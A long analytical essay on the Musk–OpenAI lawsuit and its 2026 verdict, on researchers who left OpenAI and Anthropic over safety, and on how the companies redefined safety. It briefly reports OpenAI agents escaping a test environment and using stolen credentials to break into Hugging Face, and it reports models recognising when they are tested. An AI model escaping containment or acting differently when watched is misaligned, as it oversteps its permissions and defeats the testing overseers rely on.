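OpenAI denied that anyone had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. Sarah Eddy, one of its lawyers, told jurors that Musk had given his money without conditions, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Some evidence supports her. OpenAI disclosed no agreement with Musk in its 2016 application for tax exemption, and Microsoft said it had found no special conditions when it checked before investing.

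The founding papers are less clear. Gonzalez Rogers quoted language committing OpenAI to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit" and not to operate for anyone's private gain. "Seek to" states an aim and leaves room for exceptions. American charities must accept a rule against private gain to qualify for tax exemption. She still thought Musk had enough evidence to go to a jury. She reasoned that a gift for medical research can create a trust even at a hospital that already does medical research.

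OpenAI also argued that Musk had known about the for-profit plans. On August 31, 2018, Altman sent him a draft term sheet for the capped-profit company, and the following March he sent a draft of the announcement. Musk answered neither. When press coverage of the new company began, he asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it. These exchanges are strong evidence that Musk knew the company existed, but weaker evidence that he understood what OpenAI was doing. Altman had written to him that investors should "never expect a profit". Gonzalez Rogers found no sign that Altman told Musk how high the profit cap was, or that OpenAI had moved nearly all its assets out of the nonprofit.

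The defendants answered the charge that they had looted a charity by pointing out that the OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth about $200 billion. Molo, Musk's lawyer, replied that a bank robber can't defend himself by saying how much money he left in the bank, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. He added that the Foundation had hired its first employees only a month before the trial and now mainly made grants. The stake's value is good evidence that the charity became richer, but a large endowment would not satisfy the terms of Musk's gift if they required open-source research by a nonprofit.

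The defence also attacked Musk's motives. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) wrote that he wanted to build a competitor that would take the lead in AI "not for humanity but for Elon Musk". He had founded xAI, a for-profit company, in 2023. Two years later he led a group of for-profit investors in an unsuccessful $97 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets, even though he was arguing that AGI belonged in a nonprofit. Although he asked for the damages, up to $150 billion, to go to OpenAI's foundation instead of to him, he also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit business. That would have badly damaged one of xAI's main competitors, but he could have been right about the charity even if he sued partly for that reason.

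### What the witnesses said about the founding promises

Musk testified over three days. AP reported that he told jurors the case was very simple, because "it's not OK to steal a charity". When William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, cross-examined him, Musk became combative and complained that the questions were "designed to trick me".

The timing of Musk's claims was a particular problem for him. He said that Microsoft's investments in 2019 and 2021 had not seemed a problem, and that he realised OpenAI had broken its word only with Microsoft's $10 billion deal in 2023. Molo called that deal a "horse of a different color". Yet Musk had tweeted in September 2020 that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI, and Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, repeatedly brought up the tweet. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026),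 Musk argued that the 2023 deal removed the caps on investors' profits. But Microsoft's return still had a cap after that deal.

According to Daily Journal's summary, Musk also told jurors that he left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit company and would not give him a fair share of the equity. If so, he was complaining about his share of a for-profit company, which fits badly with having given money on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit. His objection that the for-profit arm had become "the main thing" suggests that he might have accepted a smaller one. That is more believable, given his part in the 2017 talks, but a limit on the arm's size would be hard to enforce because nobody had agreed on one.

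Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that a young safety researcher at OpenAI cautioned Musk at a staff meeting that racing to build AGI could be unsafe, and that Musk called him a "jackass".

Altman responded to the charge of betrayal by testifying that Musk "had abandoned us", failed to keep his promises and put the mission in jeopardy. Altman's former colleagues Toner, McCauley and Murati damaged his credibility more than Musk did, because all three had questioned his honesty. But their evidence mostly concerned 2022 and 2023, so it bears only indirectly on what he promised Musk years earlier.

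Brockman's main problem was his journal. He testified that the mission was his first priority, and Molo confronted him with the entry calling it morally bankrupt to convert OpenAI without Musk. Brockman also disclosed that his stake in the company was worth about $30 billion. He could not have foreseen such a sum in 2015, so it is poor evidence of why he helped found OpenAI, but it makes his 2017 question about how to reach $1 billion harder to dismiss as an idle thought.

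Savitt exaggerated when he said after the trial that all the evidence except Musk's own testimony had supported the defendants. Altman and Brockman had expressed support for the nonprofit in writing in the autumn of 2017, and Musk said in his deposition that he kept funding OpenAI once he understood that "the fundamental mission of being a nonprofit open-source company continued". But he had already given most of his money by then, and a donor can't normally attach terms to a gift after making it. The 2017 assurances therefore matter mainly for the office rent he kept paying until 2020. For the earlier donations he needed a promise from 2015 or 2016, and the best candidates are broad statements of purpose in emails and founding papers.

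### How much the jury heard about AI's dangers

Before the jurors arrived one day, Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". The Durango Herald reported that Musk partly got round her guidance. She was stricter with Stuart Russell, a leading AI safety researcher who testified as an expert, refusing to let him tell jurors that AGI might wipe out humanity and barring the word "extinction" as prejudicial.

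Molo protested that the danger was real and that "we all could die". TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die* reported that Gonzalez Rogers found it ironic that Musk, despite these risks, was "creating a company that is in the exact space". NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* reported that she also said she suspected plenty of people did not want to put the future of humanity in Musk's hands.

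The judge's ruling was reasonable. Whether AGI could kill everyone has no bearing on whether Musk's gift came with conditions, and frightened jurors might have punished OpenAI just for building it. Historians probably lost little, because Russell would have given his own view of the danger, not the founders'. But her limits affected what the lawyers asked. Safety came up mostly as a matter of company procedure, such as whether Altman told directors the truth about safety reviews. The lawyers seem to have spent much less time on what the founders feared in 2015 and what they planned to do about it.

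### A verdict about dates

The jury heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses, then closing arguments. It began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on May 18, and at 10:23 a court official handed Gonzalez Rogers a note that it had finished. She was holding a hearing on remedies, where an expert for Musk, C. Paul Wazzan, had spent an hour explaining how he traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

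All nine jurors agreed both claims against OpenAI were filed too late. The jury was only advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its finding, but she adopted it immediately. She said a substantial amount of evidence supported it and that she had been ready to "dismiss on the spot", according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

Each claim failed if Musk knew, or should have known, before a certain date that he could bring it. The time limit for the unjust enrichment claim was two years, though many reports mention only a three-year limit.

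| Claim | Defendants | Cutoff date | Jury's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI Foundation | August 5, 2021 | Too late |
| Unjust enrichment | The same three and OpenAI's business | August 5, 2022 | Too late |
| Aiding and abetting the breach | Microsoft | November 14, 2021 | None; the claim fell with the first |

According to Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, jurors answered questions 1 and 3 on the verdict form, both about timing, then skipped the rest as instructed. They therefore did not decide whether a trust existed or whether anyone had breached it.

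MLex's specialist report *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) wrongly described a verdict that the defendants "did not breach Elon Musk's charitable trust". Savitt went further, calling the decision "substantive" and saying the jury had found that Musk held his claims back to use against a competitor. Jurors had to decide when Musk could have sued, but the verdict form had no question about why he waited. They also skipped the question on "unclean hands", the defence that Musk's own misconduct should bar his claims. Savitt told reporters outside court that OpenAI was a "mission-driven organization", but the jury had not found this either.

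Musk made the opposite mistake, treating a finding that he sued too late as if it meant his claim was good. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes a post in which he wrote that Altman and Brockman had certainly stolen a charity and that "The only question is WHEN they did it!"

To reach their verdict, jurors needed to decide only that Musk should have known what was happening, so the verdict does not establish that he did know. They also did not have to say which event should have alerted him. Some may have had the 2018 term sheet in mind, and others the 2019 announcement or his own tweet.

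The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Musk also complained that Gonzalez Rogers had given out "a free license to loot charities if you can keep the looting quiet". That overstates the rule, because the limitations period does not start until the donor has reason to know of the breach. He had a better argument in his earlier filings, where he said that OpenAI had changed gradually. A donor watching a gradual change may have no case at first, and by the time he is sure he has one, a court may decide that he should have noticed earlier.

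### The state of the appeal

Musk immediately said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The trial did not cover some of his claims, including antitrust and false advertising, or OpenAI's counterclaims, so Molo planned to ask Gonzalez Rogers for permission to appeal without waiting for the rest of the case. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Ninth Circuit had ruled. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports only that Musk announced an appeal, though its headline suggests he had already filed one in May. His company xAI appealed in July in a separate lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of taking trade secrets, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

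An appeal would be hard to win, because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact. Murray and Andhov expect the court to consider only a narrow legal question, perhaps that of when a reasonable person in Musk's position should have understood that OpenAI had changed. Even if Musk won the appeal, the most likely result would be another trial. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could also act, but they had already accepted the restructuring.

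### The lawsuit as a historical source

The case was far more useful to historians than to Musk, because the public record now includes Brockman's journal, Microsoft's internal emails and sworn accounts from all four founders at the centre of the dispute. James Rubinowitz, who teaches a course on AI in litigation, told Local News Matters that OpenAI had won but that the worst evidence about its governance was now permanently public.

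A good deal of the material in the case remains hidden. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers granted the parties' joint request to seal material. She said that much of it was irrelevant to the motions before her and that she would reconsider if anyone used the same documents at trial. The public copy of OpenAI's (2025) motion for a ruling without a trial has redactions. Gonzalez Rogers also kept some subjects from the jury, including Musk's use of ketamine, as Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* (2026) reported. Because the verdict ended the hearing on remedies, she never ruled on Wazzan's attempt to trace OpenAI's value to Musk's money.

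The court's own account of events also needs careful reading. In her January order, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Musk had insisted throughout the 2017 talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor", repeating the misleadingly shortened quotation that his lawyers used. She introduced the section as undisputed except where noted, so a reader could easily take the sentence for an established fact. But at that stage of a case, a judge has to read the evidence as favourably as possible to the side opposing the motion, which was Musk.

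The time limits gave both sides reasons to shade their testimony. Musk needed to show that he became alarmed late, so his recollection that the 2019 and 2021 deals did not trouble him deserves some suspicion. The defendants needed to show that he knew early, so they had reason to exaggerate how fully they had informed him. They also had to argue that he knew of a wrong they denied committing. Emails from 2018 and 2019 are safer evidence of what Musk knew and when than the witnesses' 2026 testimony.

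Lawyers on both sides were looking for evidence about promises made to Musk on legal structure and open source. The case produced far less evidence about what OpenAI told its other donors, who together had given more than twice as much as Musk. It also produced little evidence about why researchers joined OpenAI, and DeepMind and Anthropic came up mainly as rivals or possible partners.

The case may make later history harder to write, because executives who watched lawyers read Brockman's private notes to a jury have good reason not to keep notes of their own.

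## What departing employees said about safety, 2024 to 2026

Most witnesses in Musk's case had been founders, directors or executives. Between 2024 and 2026, several researchers below that level left OpenAI and Anthropic and publicly explained why. They knew from daily work how the companies treated safety, though most had arrived long after the founding and some had joined a competitor.

Departing employees' statements mix observations, judgments and forecasts. A researcher can see a manager refuse a request for computers, but the researcher's explanation for the refusal is a judgment, and an estimate of when AI might kill everyone is a forecast.

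### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI more capable than all people combined. The company admitted it had no solution yet. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, and OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024 both resigned within days of each other. OpenAI then closed the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

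Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time. His claim about safety culture was a judgment, and almost anyone who leads a research team thinks it deserves more resources. But he also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which he was in a position to know.

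About half a dozen people familiar with the team supported him on this. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports their claims that the team never got anything close to the promised amount, and that executives repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, including spare capacity between quarterly budgets. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

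The pledge was so vague that OpenAI may not technically have broken it by May 2024. One source told Kahn that nobody explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI was on schedule when it closed the team. It could still have kept the promise by giving the computing to alignment researchers elsewhere in the company, but a reader of the 2023 announcement would hardly have expected the team to close within a year.

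Kahn's sources disagreed about when the chip shortage began. Five said it got worse after the board fired Altman in November 2023. Sutskever never returned to work after that, and he was the only person on the team with enough influence to get it more chips. Another source said the team had been short from the start. If the shortage began mainly after the firing, OpenAI's leaders may have meant their promise and then neglected it once Sutskever was absent. If the team was short from the start, they probably never set the chips aside. The budgets for the second half of 2023 would show which account is right.

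Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". In defence of their record, Brockman said in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims* that OpenAI had called for international governance of AGI before such calls were popular. For the future, they put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about how to make later ones safe. People who care about safety can reasonably prefer that approach, but it was a change from 2023, when OpenAI presented the control of superintelligence as urgent enough to reserve a share of its computers for it.

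By August 2024, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, according to Fortune (2024). It named eight people who left after Leike and Sutskever, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, and reported that employees had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left in October, partly because of limits on what he could publish.

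It is hard to tell from the number of departures why people left. Schulman went to Anthropic, as Leike had, to work more on alignment. But his farewell post said that he was not leaving over a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI, and that the company's leaders had been committed to it. Schulman had a friendship with those leaders to protect, while Leike's new employer benefited when OpenAI looked careless. The two men may also have had different experiences, since Schulman was not running the team that kept asking for chips.

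### How exit agreements kept people quiet

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022, quit in April 2024. He told the news site Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. OpenAI wanted him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company. He refused, even though he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

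Much of an OpenAI employee's pay came as equity that vested over time, and employees normally regard vested equity as theirs. But under OpenAI's documents, people who left could lose their vested equity if they didn't sign a release within 60 days. Signing meant promising never to criticize the company or reveal that the promise existed. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

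After another former employee hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat and told him he could not take part in future share sales unless he signed. Because OpenAI was a private company, the occasional sales it organized were the main way for employees to turn equity into money. Excluding him could make his shares useless to him for years, while OpenAI could still truthfully say it had not taken any away.

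The secrecy made the agreements especially damaging to the public record, because outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who kept quiet was content or was protecting a few million dollars. William Saunders left the Superalignment team in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked why. The following year he joined a brief by former employees criticizing OpenAI's restructuring, filed in Musk's lawsuit (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). He may have had other reasons for keeping quiet in 2024, but it would have been wrong to take his silence for contentment.

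Altman apologized the day after Vox's first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he "did not know this was happening". Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Vox then published papers from April 2023 that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. Altman had signed them, but he may have been telling the truth, since chief executives do sign papers they have not read closely. Kwon had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day rule.

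On May 23 OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it also released most of them from their promise not to criticize the company, except where OpenAI had made the same promise to them.

Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept his shares. He could not have counted on that when he refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement, so he almost certainly believed his own criticism. Leike may also have taken a risk, because he posted his complaints six days before OpenAI lifted the restrictions. Either man could still be wrong about OpenAI, and Kokotajlo gave few details of what he had seen. He still had to keep the company's information confidential.

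In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for more freedom to warn the public about AI. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the letter for offering few specifics. The criticism was fair, but the signers were asking for permission to give them. When a warning is vague, it is hard to tell whether the person giving it has no details or is legally barred from sharing them.

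In June 2025 two watchdog groups collected much of the criticism in a report called the OpenAI Files. *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (The Tech Oversight Project, 2025), which announced the report, mentioned more than 200 sources, including accounts from dozens of former employees. Nolan noted in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (2025) that much of the material had already appeared in the press. The collection is therefore useful as an index but adds fewer independent accounts than its size suggests. Its compilers were also campaigning to keep OpenAI's profit caps. One of them said that Altman had "refused to invest in product safety", a stronger claim than Leike's complaint that his team had too little computing power.

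### Two resignations at Anthropic

Anthropic had hired several of OpenAI's critics, and until 2026 its own staff rarely criticised it in the same way. That February Mrinank Sharma, who had led its Safeguards Research Team for about a year, resigned, warning in a letter that "the world is in peril". He blamed AI, biological weapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises". Since joining in 2023, he had studied why chatbots flatter their users and worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism.

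One sentence in Sharma's letter was directly about Anthropic, and its meaning depends on how much of it is quoted. The BBC report *AI safety leader says 'world is in peril'* quoted him as saying that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". In the full sentence, which The Decoder printed, he said he had seen in himself, in the organization and in society at large how hard it is to live by one's values. The Decoder took this to suggest that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles, but the sentence reads at least as much like a remark about human weakness.

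Sharma presumably felt the pressures he described, but he did not say what anyone had wanted him to do. In *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Landymore called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Landymore also suspects that many public resignations advertise the departing employee's next venture, but Sharma's hardly fits that description, since he said he hoped to study poetry. Anthropic does not seem to have responded publicly to the letter.

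Jacob Coxon's resignation on September 8 attracted far more attention. Coxon, 27, had spent three years on research into training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote in a series of posts on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understood the danger but had locked themselves into a race because they believed that no rival would behave as responsibly.

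He told Axios, however, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He feared that it would have to, because a company under pressure to race might "skip steps in the oversight process". His charge of irresponsibility was therefore mainly an objection to taking part in the race at all. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, so he could easily have missed things, good or bad.

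He said that models recognising when they are being tested had become "just a daily fact" of the work. This is a safety problem. If a model behaves well because it has detected a test, developers learn little about how it would behave otherwise. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), he also told The Wall Street Journal that in the most aggressive scenarios, events could be out of control by the end of 2027.

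Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which might gain if its rival's reputation suffered, but he attacked OpenAI as well. Some people suspected a publicity stunt before Anthropic's share sale. State of AI replied, sensibly, that no bank preparing such a sale would want one of the company's senior researchers discussing human extinction that week.

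Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, wrote that Coxon was right and that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also considered the risk from current models low, which many headlines left out. His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

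Both men probably had more to lose than Coxon by saying this, because they still worked for a company that was about to sell shares. Their percentages and fears are opinions about the future, but the men are very well placed to report what their colleagues believe.

*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that neither company immediately answered questions, and noted that Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". A spokesperson later said that Anthropic had long been open about AI's benefits and risks and was building models with strong safeguards, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*. That did not really answer Coxon's accusation that Anthropic was racing towards a danger it openly acknowledged.

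Critics and executives favoured similar remedies, despite the accusation of "gambling". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the American government to help "deliberately pace" AI development. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that both Coxon and Amodei had signed an appeal by more than a thousand people. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also favoured voluntary slowdowns and binding rules that week, and stayed in his job. Critics and executives disagreed mainly about whether someone who wants everyone to slow down should keep building AI in the meantime.

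### The dismissals at OpenAI in autumn 2026

By then people were leaving OpenAI over a wider range of complaints. Tom Cunningham, an economist, told colleagues in a farewell message that his research team was becoming "a de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Kwon rejected this in an internal memo, Windows Central reported. In February 2026, the same week Sharma left Anthropic, the researcher Zoe Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT. She feared the ads could be used to manipulate people who had confided in the chatbot. OpenAI also fired a safety executive who had opposed plans for erotic content. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO.

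The most bitter dispute followed OpenAI's disclosure in July that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) relayed reports that some of the information they allegedly shared might have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

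The three then sent a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and published it, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). Korbak said that OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was how he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping it possible to monitor AI systems. According to the letter, he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its short-term corporate interests. The three also feared that the company's statements about their dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly.

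OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what they had shared.

Both sides could be describing the same messages. Korbak might have broken a rule by giving METR's investigators something he thought they needed, and OpenAI might have enforced the rule without caring that the subject was safety. Korbak knows what OpenAI told him, but neither he nor Balesni could know what the executives were thinking. All three had lost their jobs and had reason to present the loss as a matter of principle. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reason to deny that it punished people for raising concerns. The messages to METR, and OpenAI's treatment of employees who sent similar material elsewhere,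 would be better evidence than either statement.

OpenAI had faced a similar accusation before. In 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, for sharing a brainstorming document with outside researchers, which it considered a leak. He says the company told him he would only have been warned if he had not also written a memo about its poor security. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his dismissal.

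Axios wrote that researchers, "particularly from Google", had also resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested, but it named none of them. This is too little detail to compare their complaints with those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What later complaints can show about the founders

Kokotajlo, Sharma and Coxon joined companies that already existed, so they have no first-hand knowledge of why anyone founded them. The promises they discuss are also mostly recent. OpenAI made its 20% pledge more than seven years after its founding. If its executives never intended to keep the pledge, that would damage their credibility in 2023, but it would not show what Altman, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever feared in 2015. The exit terms are slightly closer to the founding, dating from 2019, the year OpenAI first took investors' money. They are hard to reconcile with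 a Charter written so that the public could hold the company to account.

Todor Markov, who called the Charter a smokescreen, is the only former employee here who drew a conclusion about the original motive. He told Goldman that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI shares, so he stood to lose money if Musk won, which is evidence that he was sincere. But he was judging by what OpenAI did years later, and leaders who believed in the Charter in 2018 but found it inconvenient by 2024 could have acted the same way.

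The complaints about Anthropic suggest the opposite. Coxon and Hubinger both described a company whose staff sincerely think AI could kill everyone, and if Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, the founders probably think so too. Coxon repeated the argument that a careful group should build AGI before a careless one does. He thought this argument was leading Anthropic somewhere terrible, but he did not suggest that people there were pretending to believe it. They could believe it and still be ambitious, since it gives ambitious people a strong reason to try to build AGI first.

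Of the departing employees, Sutskever can say the most about OpenAI's founding because he was there. In early 2016 he was writing about the risk of someone unscrupulous building an unsafe AI, and in 2023 he chose to lead the team meant to solve the problem of control. That later choice makes it hard to dismiss his early concern as just a way to recruit people. After leaving in 2024, he started another AI company.

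## How the three companies changed what they meant by safety

The employees who resigned over safety had different complaints. Leike wanted more computers for research on controlling superhuman AI, Hitzig worried about advertising in ChatGPT, and Coxon objected to the AI race itself. The companies have used the word "safety" just as loosely, and its meaning in their own documents has changed over the years.

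### Five things called safety

Most uses of "safety" in the companies' texts have one or more of these meanings:

- Preventing loss of control of very capable AI.
- Preventing concentration of power in the hands of whoever controls AGI.
- Limiting misuse and dangerous releases, by keeping the technology away from people who would use it for fraud, hacking or weapons.
- Restraining a race, so that competition does not push developers to skip precautions.
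- Making products reliable and harmless, so that a chatbot does not give false, insulting or biased answers.

These aims can conflict. Publishing a model's code makes it harder for one company to dominate, but easier for criminals to use the model. Companies also have a stronger commercial reason to pursue some aims than others. Customers pay for a reliable chatbot, so a company would work on reliability even if its leaders weren't concerned about AGI, whereas a company that holds back while its competitors push ahead may lose customers, staff and investors.

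### GPT-2 and the case for learning by release

In its first years, OpenAI wrote about safety mostly as a matter of who would control AGI, and in the 2018 Charter it added the danger of a race. But its best-known early act of caution was about misuse. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the trained model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It instead published a smaller version, 8% of the full size according to MIT Technology Review.

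In May OpenAI replaced this refusal with a "staged release", publishing larger versions at intervals while selected research institutions studied the full model. That November, it released the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). OpenAI wrote that it had "continued with our original staged release plan", which made the staged release look planned from the start, although by MIT Technology Review's account OpenAI adopted the plan only in May.

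Some other developers followed OpenAI's example. Six months later, OpenAI reported that Hugging Face had decided not to release the large GPT-2 model, and that researchers in Seattle had held back the large versions of a similar model called GROVER. OpenAI had hoped to gain this kind of influence by being a leading laboratory. But other developers had released larger models by November, so withholding GPT-2 could have delayed misuse by a few months at most. The decision also made OpenAI look powerful shortly before it announced it was taking investors' money. The timing may be a coincidence, since the Charter had already said that safety concerns would lead OpenAI to publish less.

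OpenAI kept the next model, GPT-3, on its own computers and sold access to it, so it could watch for misuse and cut off customers while earning money. By February 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it was arguing for gradual release as a safety measure, because society would have time to adapt and developers would learn things they could not learn in a laboratory. *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, attributed the GPT-2 decision to OpenAI's earlier belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap, which had led it to treat weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, each of which would help it make the next one safe.

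This is a good argument about misuse and unreliable products, because users find such faults quickly and the company can fix them. It is much weaker for loss of control, where the first serious failure might be impossible to undo. It also assumes most of the danger begins when the public gets the model, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment.

### The mission on OpenAI's tax returns

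OpenAI's nonprofit must describe its mission each year on its US tax return, and the IRS can use the description to judge whether it still qualifies for its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects the wording for 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | It wants to "help the world build safe AI technology", share its plans openly, and be free of any need for a financial return |
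| 2018 | It drops the sentence about sharing its plans and capabilities |
| 2021 | It will itself "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 | It adds "safely" to its aim of building AI that benefits humanity |
| 2024 | It cuts the text to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity |

The 2018 deletion matches the Charter's warning about publishing less, and the word "deploy" in 2021 matches the move towards selling access.

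The 2024 version attracted the most criticism. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" and that every previous filing had included it. According to Willison's record, the word first appeared in 2022, though the filings had mentioned "safe AI" from the beginning. The one remaining sentence gave the same mission as OpenAI's Charter, which had also stated it without "safely". OpenAI may have been bringing its tax return into line with the mission it was already using.

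OpenAI's deletion of the words about money is more telling. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 still described the nonprofit's mission as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The next return, which omitted that phrase, came out in November 2025, the month after OpenAI removed the caps on investors' profits. But revenue was already a leading goal inside the company in 2022. OpenAI could answer that the return covered only the nonprofit, not the business below it. Even so, a historian who relied on the tax returns would date OpenAI's shift toward commerce several years too late.

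### Anthropic's promise to pause

In March 2023, the month it introduced Claude, Anthropic gave a full account of what it meant by safety. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it gave two reasons to worry. The first was loss of control, which it compared to chess, where a grandmaster can easily spot a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly ever spot a grandmaster's. The second was that rapid progress would disrupt jobs, economies and the balance of power within and between countries, and might start races in which companies or governments deployed AI they could not trust. Anthropic also mentioned toxic, biased and dishonest chatbots, partly as early examples of how AI can depart from its makers' intentions.

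Anthropic said it did not know whether making advanced AI safe would be easy, difficult or impossible. If it was impossible, the company's job would be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world could stop developing such AI. Anthropic said it should act as though safety might be impossible until it had enough evidence to rule that out.

Anthropic also said that it built large models itself because some safety methods work only on them, including Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. It recognized that this work could speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. It said that it generally did not publish research that made models more capable, and that it had waited to release Claude until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

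In September 2023 Anthropic turned its concerns into conditional rules in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time.

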